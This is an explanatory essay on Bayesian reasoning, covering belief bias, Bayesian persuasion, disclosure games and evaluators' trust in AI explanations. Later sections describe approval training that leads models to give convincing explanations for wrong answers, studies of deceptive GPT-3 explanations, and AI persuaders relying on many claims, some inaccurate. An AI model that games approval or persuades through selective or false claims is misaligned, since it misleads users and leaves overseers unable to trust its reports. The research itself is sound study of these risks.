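A lower threshold is still an error in these experiments, because half the arguments were valid whether or not the conclusion was believable. Outside the laboratory, the truth of a conclusion can be evidence about whether the argument is valid, because a valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion. Suppose a listener knows that the premises are true, thinks that half of such arguments are valid, and expects the invalid ones to reach a true conclusion 60% of the time. Learning that the conclusion is true should raise her probability that the argument is valid from 0.5 to 0.63, and learning that it is false should lower it to 0.

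The students couldn't use this shortcut, because the researchers had told them to suppose that the premises were true. It follows from those premises that some cigarettes aren't addictive, whether or not that is so in reality. If the researchers had asked what to believe about cigarettes, the students could sensibly have rejected the conclusion. A student who gives "some cigarettes are not addictive" a probability of 0.05 can't coherently give the premises together more than 0.05, because the conclusion follows from them, so she should doubt that everything addictive is expensive.

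### A test with two questions

Most everyday arguments are deductively invalid, so it is more useful to ask how much support they give their conclusions. The Bayesian account makes a definite prediction about belief bias. The prior should affect the posterior but not the likelihood ratio, as with the two patients who heard the same doctor. People with different priors should therefore disagree when asked how convinced they are, but agree when asked how strongly the evidence supports the claim. A participant who gives the same answer to both questions is probably judging the conclusion each time.

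Many people would struggle to state a likelihood ratio, but a researcher can calculate one from their beliefs before and after the argument. If one reader moves from 0.8 to 0.97 after reading about a drug trial, and another moves from 0.2 to 0.5 after reading about the same trial, the first change implies a ratio of 8 and the second a ratio of 4. If both readers know the trial's error rates, at least one of them has weighed it wrongly. The method needs care when beliefs are close to 0 or 1. A move from 0.95 to 0.98 implies a ratio of 2.6, while a move to 0.99 implies 5.2, so an error of one percentage point in the final belief doubles the apparent force of the argument.

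According to Hahn, such comparisons can also show whether people depart further from Bayes' theorem on one topic than on another. Researchers can compare climate change and nanotechnology in this way, for example, even though people may start with very different beliefs about the two and the evidence on them differs in quality. A larger departure on a politically charged topic would be better evidence of bias than the mere fact that people disagree about it.

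### When a surprising result casts doubt on the study

The prediction that people with different priors should agree about the evidence assumes that they know how good it is. They often don't, and then their priors can legitimately affect how they judge a study. Evans and his colleagues cite a 1979 finding by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper that people take studies they agree with at face value and criticise the methods of the others. Jonathan Koehler found in 1993 that scientists, too, rated studies higher when the results agreed with their beliefs, and he gave a Bayesian analysis of when they should. The reasoning is the same as when an unlikely claim lowers a listener's trust in its source.

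Suppose a trial of a herbal remedy has a 0.6 probability of being sound. A sound trial gives the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one reports success half the time whether or not the remedy works. A sceptic gives the remedy a 0.05 probability of working, and a believer gives it 0.8. The table shows the probability each should assign to the trial being sound once they know the result.

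| | Trial reports success | Trial reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Believer | 0.69 | 0.44 |

A believer and a sceptic each think better of a trial that agrees with them, and neither has made a mistake. The sceptic expects a sound trial to report success only 14% of the time, while a useless one would do so half the time. A reported success therefore makes the sceptic think that the trial was probably useless.

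This doesn't justify the sceptic in ignoring the result. Before anyone knew the outcome, both listeners gave a success report a probability of 0.74 if the remedy works and 0.26 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.8 for both, so the sceptic should raise the probability that the remedy works from 0.05 to 0.13, and the believer from 0.8 to 0.92. They may disagree about how well the researchers did their work, but they should agree about how much the report favours the remedy.

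The sceptic would be wrong to judge the trial poor because its result is so unlikely, and then discount the result because the trial is poor. This uses the surprise twice, since the ratio of 2.8 already allows for the chance that the trial was useless. If the sceptic puts the lowered figure of 0.30 back into the calculation, the ratio drops to 1.6 and the probability rises only to 0.08. The physicist made the same kind of double-counting error when she reused her tracks, but here the error protects an old belief.

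The lowered figure should also be used for other claims by the same researchers, as it was for the two strangers. After a few such episodes, the sceptic and the believer may disagree about which research methods are any good, and from then on the same evidence can move their beliefs further apart. Suppose they read two trials with different designs, one reporting success and the other failure. The believer gives the design that reported success a 0.8 probability of being sound and the other design 0.3, and the sceptic gives the reverse. The believer's probability for the claim rises from 0.8 to 0.92, while the sceptic's falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp analysed cases of divergence with Bayesian networks in 2014 and concluded that polarisation isn't always irrational. Hahn and Adam Harris argued in the same year that many findings that psychologists report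 as bias don't establish it, because a rational person could show the same pattern.

Some patterns are errors whatever a person's priors are:

- Calling an argument valid because its conclusion is true, after agreeing to suppose the premises and asking only what follows from them.
- Giving evidence with known error rates a different likelihood ratio depending on whether its result is welcome.
- Counting a result's implausibility against the study and then counting the study's poor quality against the result.
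- Becoming more confident in a claim whichever way a test turns out. If a success would raise the sceptic's probability from 0.05 to 0.13, a failure has to lower it, here to 0.02.

A critic usually can't spot the second error just because someone calls a study they disagree with "flawed". The critic also needs to know what that person thought of the method beforehand. A practical check is to have people rate the method before and after they see the results. Any change in their rating must then come from the results, and Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how large it should be.

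### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People also judge other people's reasoning by whether its conclusion proved true. In *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others*, Anderson, Leventhal and colleagues (2019) showed 98 students an imaginary doctor's decisions about whether a pregnant woman was carrying one fetus or twins. The students saw how common each kind of pregnancy was, how accurate the doctor's test was and what it had shown. They also saw the truth, which the doctor couldn't have known.

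In one version, 5% of women were carrying twins and the test was right 70% of the time. Out of 1,000 women, the test would indicate twins for 35 of the 50 who were carrying twins and 285 of the 950 who weren't. Only 35 of those 320 results, or 11%, would be correct, so a reasonable doctor should conclude that there is one fetus even when the test indicates twins. The same was true in every version. The table gives the approximate percentage of "yes" answers, calculated from the average scores, when the researchers asked whether the doctor had drawn the most reasonable conclusion.

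| Doctor's conclusion | Turned out right | Turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Took into account how rare twins are | 67% | 54% |
| Ignored how rare twins are | 59% | 39% |

The students gave some credit for good reasoning and more for a correct answer. They rated a doctor who reasoned badly and got lucky slightly higher than one who reasoned well and was unlucky.

Normally a good outcome is some evidence of good judgment, since doctors who reason well are right more often. A patient who knows nothing else about a doctor can fairly judge the doctor by their record. But the students had all the information the doctor was said to have, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the reasoning. A student could justify using the outcome only by suspecting that the doctor had other evidence, such as a scan, that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

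In a second experiment, 141 people recruited online saw the figures as percentages, as numbers of women, or as numbers drawn in a chart. The outcome again affected people's ratings. The chart made ratings depend more on whether the doctor had taken the rarity of twins into account than either other format did. Anderson and her co-authors think it helped because it showed groups within groups, such as the women with a "twins" result among all those carrying one fetus. But the experiment didn't show that the chart reduced the effect of the outcome. Only 75 participants answered all four attention checks correctly, though the chart's advantage was clearer among careful participants.

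### Content effects in language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might share people's belief bias. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested this in 2022 with syllogisms and two other kinds of logic problem. Like people, the models answered more accurately when the content of a problem supported the logical answer, which researchers call a content effect.

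In 2025 Leonardo Bertolazzi, Sandro Pezzelle and Raffaella Bernardi looked for a cause inside the models. They found that models represent "valid" and "plausible" in similar ways, and that pushing a model's internal state towards "plausible" made it more likely to call an argument valid. This effect was larger in models whose representations of the two were more alike. The finding resembles the threshold explanation of human belief bias, but similar answers don't show that people and models reach them in the same way.

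Both studies tested models that newer ones have replaced, and models have improved quickly at formal reasoning, so neither shows how large the effect is in the systems of late 2026. The effect is also easy to correct in syllogisms, because a model can replace "cigarettes" and "addictive things" with letters and check the form without the misleading content.

That remedy doesn't work for arguments whose strength depends on their content. Nobody can judge whether a wet street is good evidence of rain after "wet street" and "rain" have been replaced with letters. The test with two questions suits these arguments, and it can be used on models as well as people. A researcher can give a model the same evidence with different stated priors, and ask it separately how probable the claim is and how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The first answer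 should change with the prior. If the error rates are stated and the second answer changes too, the conclusion is affecting how the model assesses the evidence.

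## What a speaker who chooses the evidence can do to a rational listener

So far the likelihood ratio has been a fixed property of the evidence. A trial had certain error rates, and the listener had to weigh its result correctly. But the person who designs the trial may want a particular answer. In economists' models of this situation, a sender chooses what information to provide, and a receiver updates on it and acts. Economists have worked out how much a self-interested sender can gain when the receiver makes no mistakes.

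### A prosecutor and a perfectly rational judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge that a defendant is guilty. Both initially assign a probability of 0.3 to his guilt. The judge cares only about reaching the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

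The prosecutor designs an investigation before he knows the truth, deciding which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. The law then requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and that he did it to get as many convictions as possible.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation always finds the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He does best with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half the defendants with this report are guilty, so she convicts all 60, although she also knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

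The report's likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 3/7, or 7/3. The prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7, so the posterior odds are exactly 1. As the table shows, the prosecutor has chosen the weakest evidence that will still get a conviction.

| Share of innocent defendants reported as guilty | Probability of guilt after a "guilty" report | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 30% | 100% |
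| 20% | 0.68 | 44% | 86% |
| 43% (3/7) | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0% | 70% |

At exactly 0.5 the judge has no preference between the verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor wants. If she acquitted instead, he would lower the 43% very slightly and still get almost 60% of defendants convicted.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation that best serves the prosecutor. She reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, as often as if she acquitted everyone, but her mistakes change from freeing 30 guilty people in every 100 defendants to imprisoning 30 innocent ones. She reasons perfectly at every step, and ignoring the report wouldn't improve her record.

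### The limit on what a sender can achieve

The judge's posterior is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, so it averages 0.3, the same as her prior. The average posterior equals the prior for any Bayesian and any investigation, because a listener who expected the report to make her more convinced on average should already be more convinced. The prosecutor therefore can't raise the judge's average belief in guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' theorem imposes no other limit on him. For any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some investigation would produce it.

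The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts once her probability of guilt reaches 0.5, and any lower probability leads to the same acquittal. An "innocent" report lowers her probability from 0.3 to 0, which doesn't hurt him because she would have acquitted anyway. These reports let him raise her probability to 0.5 in the other cases, so she convicts.

A graph shows how much a sender can gain. The judge's probability of guilt runs along the bottom from 0 to 1, and the prosecutor's payoff, 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, runs up the side. The payoff line is flat at 0 until the probability reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1 and stays there. A string pulled tight over the top of this line would climb straight from the bottom left corner to the top of the step at 0.5, then run level. At the prior of 0.3, the string's height is 0.6, which is the prosecutor's best conviction rate.

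Mathematicians call the string's path the concave closure of the payoff line. In general, a sender's highest possible expected payoff is the height of the concave closure at the prior, and he gains from persuasion only if it is higher there than the payoff line. The beliefs he should produce are the two points where the sloping part of the string touches the payoff line, here 0 and 0.5. The judge is therefore certain of innocence when she acquits, and when she convicts she thinks guilt is just likely enough to justify it.

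If the payoff line is straight, the string lies on top of it and the sender gains nothing. For example, if the judge set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt and the prosecutor wanted the largest possible fines, the average fine would be the same whatever he investigated. When the judge must either convict or acquit, he also gains nothing if the prior is already above 0.5, since she would convict without hearing from him.

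### What would help the judge

Better reasoning can't help the judge, but a stricter standard of proof leads the prosecutor to give her more informative reports. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, he can report no more than 1 in 21 innocent defendants as guilty and still get convictions. She then convicts 33% of defendants, and the share of all defendants who are wrongly convicted falls from 30% to 3%. If 0.9 reflects how much worse she thinks it is to convict the innocent than to free the guilty, she still gains nothing by her own values, because each conviction is again only just worthwhile. But a judge who counted both mistakes equally and could commit to the stricter standard would be right 97% of the time. That standard would be hard to keep when a report put the probability of guilt at 0.6, because convicting would then look better to her than acquitting.

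Independent evidence can help even if it never changes a verdict. Suppose that after the prosecutor reports, the judge will hear a witness who is right two times in three and whose errors are unrelated to the investigation. Without the prosecutor's report, the witness couldn't change her decision, because his testimony could raise the probability of guilt only from 0.3 to 0.46, short of the 0.5 she needs to convict. But if a "guilty" report raised the probability only to 0.5, his testimony could lead her to acquit. The prosecutor therefore does best by reporting only 3 in 14 innocent defendants as guilty. A "guilty" report then raises the probability to 0.67, and contradictory testimony lowers it only to 0.5, so she convicts whatever the witness says. She convicts 45% of defendants, and 85% of her verdicts are correct.

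### When nobody holds the sender to his plan

In this model the sender openly commits to an investigation and cannot distort or hide what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is a fair approximation in some settings. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Leading medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. These rules govern what happens to the results, but the sender can still decide what to study, so a prosecutor who would have to hand over a DNA result can avoid ordering the test.

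In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied cheap talk, in which a sender who already knows the truth can say anything without penalty. A prosecutor in this position would call every defendant guilty. His word would have a likelihood ratio of 1, like that of the dishonest mechanic who tells everybody to buy new brakes, and the judge would acquit everyone. The prosecutor does worse when he is free to lie, because the judge knows he is. Cheap talk can still carry information when the two parties' interests partly align, and in Crawford and Sobel's model it carries more the more closely they align.

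In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed a speaker who must tell the truth but needn't tell all of it. Suppose inspectors give restaurants hygiene scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each restaurant decides whether to display its score. Customers know that every restaurant has a score, and they treat a restaurant that doesn't display one as having the average score of all the restaurants that don't display theirs.

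| Restaurants that stay silent | Their average score | Restaurants that would do better to display |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 only | 1 | None |

The best restaurants display their scores to avoid being taken for average ones. This lowers the average among the restaurants that don't, so the best of those display theirs too, and so on until a missing score implies a score of 1. Economists call this process unravelling. Customers learn every restaurant's score, although no law requires restaurants to display them. They rely on an argument from ignorance, since they infer a bad score from a missing one.

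Unravelling requires customers to know that each restaurant has a score to display. If half the restaurants haven't been inspected, and customers can't tell which, a restaurant with a 1 or a 2 can withhold its score and pass as uninspected. The average score behind a missing card is then 2.6, counting uninspected restaurants as 3 on average, so only restaurants with a 3 or more gain by displaying theirs.

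### How people read silence

Unravelling often fails in practice. Mathios (2000) found this for food nutrition labels, and Jin and Leslie (2003) for restaurant hygiene cards. One possible reason is that customers don't treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this explanation in a simple laboratory game between a sender with private information and a receiver.

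Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out, at least without repeated feedback.

In the restaurant example, if restaurants with a 1 or a 2 hide their scores, a customer who takes a missing card to mean an average score of 3 overrates them by 1.5 points on average. Restaurants will keep hiding poor scores as long as enough customers make this mistake to keep it profitable. Feedback might correct the mistake, but customers seldom learn the hidden scores. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

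### Testing commitment in the laboratory

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) presents one game that can represent all three situations. A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red.

The sender first announces a plan, such as "If it's red I'll say red, and if it's blue I'll say red half the time". The sender then sees the ball and can secretly change the plan. The message comes from the announced plan with a fixed probability, and otherwise from the changed one. Both players know this probability, which is the sender's degree of commitment. In some sessions senders could say anything, and in others they could stay silent but not lie.

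With full commitment and freedom to lie, this is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of 1/3, and the plan just quoted is the best one. A sender who can't lie should stay silent about every red ball and half the blue ones. When the sender is silent, the probability that the ball is red is then 0.5, and a rational receiver will guess red. Red balls are good news for the sender, but hiding them makes red more probable when the sender is silent.

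The researchers recruited 384 students at New York University, who played 25 rounds each. They measured how much information the senders gave by calculating the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make from the senders' messages. This correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal the colour. The table gives the predicted correlation, then the observed one.

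| Rule | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can't lie | 1, observed 0.90 | 0.57, observed 0.85 | 0.50, observed 0.77 |
| Sender can lie | 0, observed 0.00 | 0.50, observed 0.32 | 0.50, observed 0.34 |

The main pattern fits the theory. Commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't. Senders also went back on their plans as predicted. Among senders who could lie and had 80% commitment, the announced plans had a correlation of 0.43 and the secretly changed ones only 0.02. Receivers allowed for this, and their guesses hardly depended on the announced plan when the message probably didn't come from it.

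The sizes of the effects fit less well. With full commitment the two rules should give the same result, but senders who couldn't lie revealed far more information than they needed to, and those who could lie revealed too little. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to what they call commitment blindness, in which some senders behaved as if nobody would hold them to their plans. Such a sender says "red" about every ball if lying is allowed and reveals every red ball if it isn't.

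The receivers weren't perfect Bayesians either, and they missed some of the information in the messages. With full commitment, the correlation between the colour and their actual guesses was 0.22 when senders could lie and 0.68 when they couldn't. Their imprecision gave senders a reason to be more honest. Receivers didn't reliably guess red when the probability of red was exactly 0.5, so a sender would have earned most by telling the truth about more than half the blue balls.

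This experiment suggests that people exploit rational listeners less fully than the theory allows. But the senders were students learning an unfamiliar game in under two hours, and lawyers or advertisers with years of practice may better understand the value of commitment. The results also favour laws against false statements. In the laboratory, a ban on lying more than doubled the information that senders gave, although in theory it makes no difference to a fully committed sender.

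### Taking selected evidence for a random sample

The judge knew how the prosecutor had produced the evidence, but a listener who doesn't know, or forgets to ask, can do worse than one who hears no evidence.

Suppose a salesman has ten independent studies of a product. Each study comes out favourable 60% of the time if the product works and 40% of the time if it doesn't, so a favourable study has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The salesman shows a customer three favourable studies, or all the favourable ones if he has fewer. She starts with a probability of 0.3 that the product works and buys if it reaches 0.5.

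If the listener treats the three studies as a random sample, their combined likelihood ratio is 1.5³, or 3.4, so her probability that the product works rises to 0.59 and she buys it. But a salesman with ten studies to choose from can find three favourable ones 99% of the time if the product works and 83% of the time if it doesn't. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 0.99/0.83, or about 1.2, which raises her probability only to 0.34.

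| Customer | Buys | Makes the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the three studies as a random sample | 88% | 41% |
| Ignores the salesman | 0% | 70% |
| Knows that he picked three out of ten | 0% | 70% |
| Sees all ten studies | 15% | 78% |

The customer who trusts the sample is right less often than she would be by tossing a coin. The customer who understands how the studies were selected reasons correctly but gains nothing, because three chosen studies can never bring her probability to 0.5. Only the customer who sees all the studies benefits from the research.

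Each study is sound and supports the claim on its own. A critic who checked the salesman's argument against a list of argument types would find an ordinary appeal to scientific evidence. The fault lies in how he chose the studies, so the customer needs to know how many he had to choose from. If he had only three, and all were favourable, the ratio of 3.4 would be right. If she thought it equally likely that he had three or ten, the ratio would still be only 1.3, because a salesman with ten studies is much more likely to have three favourable ones than a salesman with only three.

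As with the drug that nobody had tested, the salesman misled her if he said that these were the only studies, and she reasoned badly if she knew about the others and ignored them. Many real customers are in between. They know that salesmen choose what to show, but they don't know how much is left out.

### Language models as senders and receivers

Since 2025, researchers have put language models into these games. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory to build a benchmark of how well models persuade a receiver whose opinion can change. The theory specifies the best that any sender could do with a given receiver, so the benchmark tests something different from whether people like a model's arguments.

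*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) includes a prompt that puts a model in the position of the judge, a receiver who shares the sender's prior, sees how the sender's messages depend on the truth, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The students in New York didn't behave like this, so researchers can't rely on that prompt alone to make a model stand in for a human listener.

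*Information Bargaining* (2025) treats persuasion as a negotiation in which the receiver can also set terms. In the prosecutor's case, the judge might announce that she will acquit everyone unless the investigation is fully accurate. If the prosecutor believes her, his best reply is to conduct a fully accurate investigation, since he prefers convicting 30% of defendants to convicting none. On this view, the sender's advantage comes partly from making the first proposal, not only from controlling the information.

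The researchers tested this idea with language models in 87 settings. They first screened five models on the 62 settings that theorists had already solved, and kept the two whose answers matched well enough, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Their results agreed with the bargaining view. But the screening selected models that reproduce published theory, which may have been in their training data. The experiment therefore shows more about whether the bargaining view is consistent with earlier theory than about how people or typical models would behave.

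A person who asks a chatbot for three reasons to believe something is in much the same position as the salesman's customer, except that she asked for the selection herself. If the chatbot could find three reasons for almost any claim, true or false, its finding them has a likelihood ratio close to 1. She would learn more by asking for the best evidence on both sides, though she would still depend on the chatbot to search equally hard for each.

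## When accepting a weak-looking justification from an AI system is rational

People who judge AI answers often accept one on the basis of a two-line explanation, a citation they never open, or the system's own statement that it is sure. Whether an evaluator (a person or model that decides whether to accept an answer) reasons badly in doing so depends on how often the system is right and on what its wrong answers look like. A critic using the traditional list of fallacies would call this an appeal to authority, and would also call it circular when the system vouches for itself.

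### Why a thin justification can be enough

Suppose a system has answered 95 of the last 100 questions about tax forms correctly, and someone asks it another. An evaluator who knows nothing else should assign a probability of about 0.95 that its answer is correct, even if the system offers no reason. A weak reason doesn't change this, unless the system usually gives better reasons when it is right.

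An explanation can also be evidence for an answer, even if it doesn't prove the answer and the evaluator can't check it, as long as right answers come with such explanations more often than wrong ones do. In a hypothetical case, a system answers 60% of some harder questions correctly, and an evaluator finds its explanations convincing for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds that the answer is right from 1.5 to 4.5, and the probability from 0.6 to 0.82.

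A citation or assurance from an AI system is evidence that an answer is right if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. If a system says "I'm sure" about 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds that the answer is right, even though it gives no reason. If the system says it about every answer, the ratio is 1 and the phrase provides no evidence, just as a label printed on every thermometer doesn't help distinguish accurate ones from inaccurate ones.

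Wrong answers might get worse explanations because it is harder to argue well for something false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support. The study measured language models' beliefs about subjective questions, then had the models argue for positions in front of a judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which the paper treats as preliminary evidence that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. This advantage helps an evaluator only to the extent that the model's beliefs are true, because a sincerely mistaken model has it too.

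### What training on approval does to the ratio

Developers train many models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. A convincing explanation earns a high score whether or not the answer is right.

Suppose this training leaves the system's accuracy at 60%, but the system now gives convincing explanations for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. The table shows the results for 100 answers.

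| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a convincing explanation | 54 | 57 |
| Wrong answers with a convincing explanation | 12 | 34 |
| Likelihood ratio of a convincing explanation | 3 | 1.1 |
| Probability that a convincing answer is right | 0.82 | 0.63 |

An evaluator who still uses the old ratio will assign each convincing answer a 0.82 probability of being correct. She has applied Bayes' theorem correctly to what she knows, but more than a third of the answers she trusts are wrong. Through trial and error, training has selected for explanations that convince her even when the answers are wrong, which is roughly what the prosecutor did deliberately.

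The mistake affects which answers she checks. Suppose accepting a wrong answer means a loss of 5 units and checking an answer means a loss of 1. Before training, the expected loss from accepting a convincing answer was 0.18 × 5 = 0.9, so checking wasn't worthwhile. After training, it is 0.37 × 5 = 1.85, so she should check every convincing answer, but she goes on accepting them because she still uses the old ratio.

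A developer who tracks approval can also wrongly conclude that the system has improved a lot. If the evaluator approves every answer she finds convincing, her approval rate rises from 66% to 91%, even though the system is right exactly as often as before.

That jump is also informative, because under the old rates even a system that was always right would convince her only 90% of the time. Either the system has become nearly perfect or its explanations have changed, and she can't tell which without checking whether some of its answers are true. She wouldn't need to check many. If she checks 20 convincing answers and finds 7 wrong, that result is 4.8 times as likely under the new rates as under the old ones.

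### Correct trust, outdated assumptions and overweighting

Three evaluators can all believe the same answer at 0.82, starting from 0.6, for different reasons.

| Diagnosis | Convincing explanations she assumes (right answers, wrong answers) | Actual figures | Belief her assumptions support | Her belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trust | 90%, 30% | 90%, 30% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Outdated assumptions | 90%, 30% | 95%, 85% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
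| Overweighting | 95%, 85% | 95%, 85% | 0.63 | 0.82 |

Only the overweighting evaluator makes a reasoning error. She knows that wrong answers nearly always come with good explanations, yet she updates on a good explanation as if its likelihood ratio were 3.

The right response depends on why the evaluator accepted the justification. Up-to-date figures would correct outdated assumptions but not overweighting, since the overweighting evaluator already has the figures. Warning an evaluator whose trust is correct would do harm if it led her to reject good answers. Outdated assumptions are also hard to tell apart from bad reasoning when an evaluator has heard that a system was retrained but gives it no thought.

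Assumptions about a system's accuracy can also be out of date. An evaluator used to a system that is right nine times in ten will put too much trust in one that is right half the time, even if she judges its explanations perfectly.

An observer who sees only how often people accept wrong answers can't tell the three apart. Experiments on evaluators can distinguish them only if the researchers also measure what participants assumed.

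### Persuasion by the number of claims

The largest recent experiments test persuasion on policy rather than answers to factual questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four of them, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first, people rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

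The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When a second experiment limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The limit also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Thirteen conditions are too few to establish a firm difference between those two figures. The number of claims also doesn't explain every result. The coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, judging by the gain that the researchers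 report, but did as well as the restricted AI, which made about 12.

More worryingly, listeners hardly noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

The number of facts a human speaker offers for a position can be evidence that the position is a good one, because facts for a poor case take time to find. Suppose a human speaker can produce a dozen facts for 60% of the positions that the evidence favours and for 20% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is then 3. If a language model can produce a dozen for nearly every position, good or bad, the ratio is close to 1, and the number of facts is almost no evidence. A listener who learned to judge arguments by talking to people would then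 give the model's list too much weight.

The data can't confirm this reading. Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners what they thought of their partner afterwards, but not what share of the claims they expected to be true, or how many claims they thought someone could find for the other side. They also leave open whether each claim persuades a little, whether more claims make it likelier that one will suit the listener, or whether people treat the number of claims as a rough sign of how strong the case is. Policy opinions also have no agreed correct answers, so nobody can say whether the people who were persuaded moved towards the truth.

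When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Explanations for wrong answers

When researchers know the correct answers, they can control the proportions of good and bad explanations that people see. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people each rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system called the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. One group saw only this label, while the other also read an explanation that GPT-3 had written by completing "This is true because..."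 or "This is false because...".

Half of the feedback was wrong. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation to the wrong label raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

The researchers also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, and suggest that novelty or emotional content may be the reason. Part of the difference could arise even if both kinds had the same force. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a 0.7 probability of being true. An honest "true" with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises this by 0.20, to 0.90. A deceptive "false" of equal force lowers it by 0.33, to 0.37. An explanation that contradicts what people already believe can shift their beliefs further. This doesn't account for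 the effect that explanations had beyond the labels, because both groups received equally wrong labels.

Participants learned only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive. A true-or-false label that is wrong half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so anyone who knew the error rate should have ignored it, but someone who took the system for a normal fact-checking tool would have been reasonable to follow it. Danry and colleagues asked participants how able, well-meaning and honest they found the system, but not how often they thought it was right. The experiment therefore can't show whether people gave the explanations too much weight or misjudged the system's accuracy.

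One finding does suggest that participants looked at the reasoning. According to an earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), people believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation didn't logically support its verdict. People who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. The earlier version also covers a second set of statements, on trivia, but their answer key contains at least one error. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that correctly says the box is bright orange as deceptive.

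In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight yes-or-no style questions each, with answers from an imaginary system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The first two columns of figures show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The other columns, calculated from these, show how often participants would be right if Theta were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time, assuming they behaved the same way.

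| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants right, Theta 50% accurate | Participants right, Theta 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

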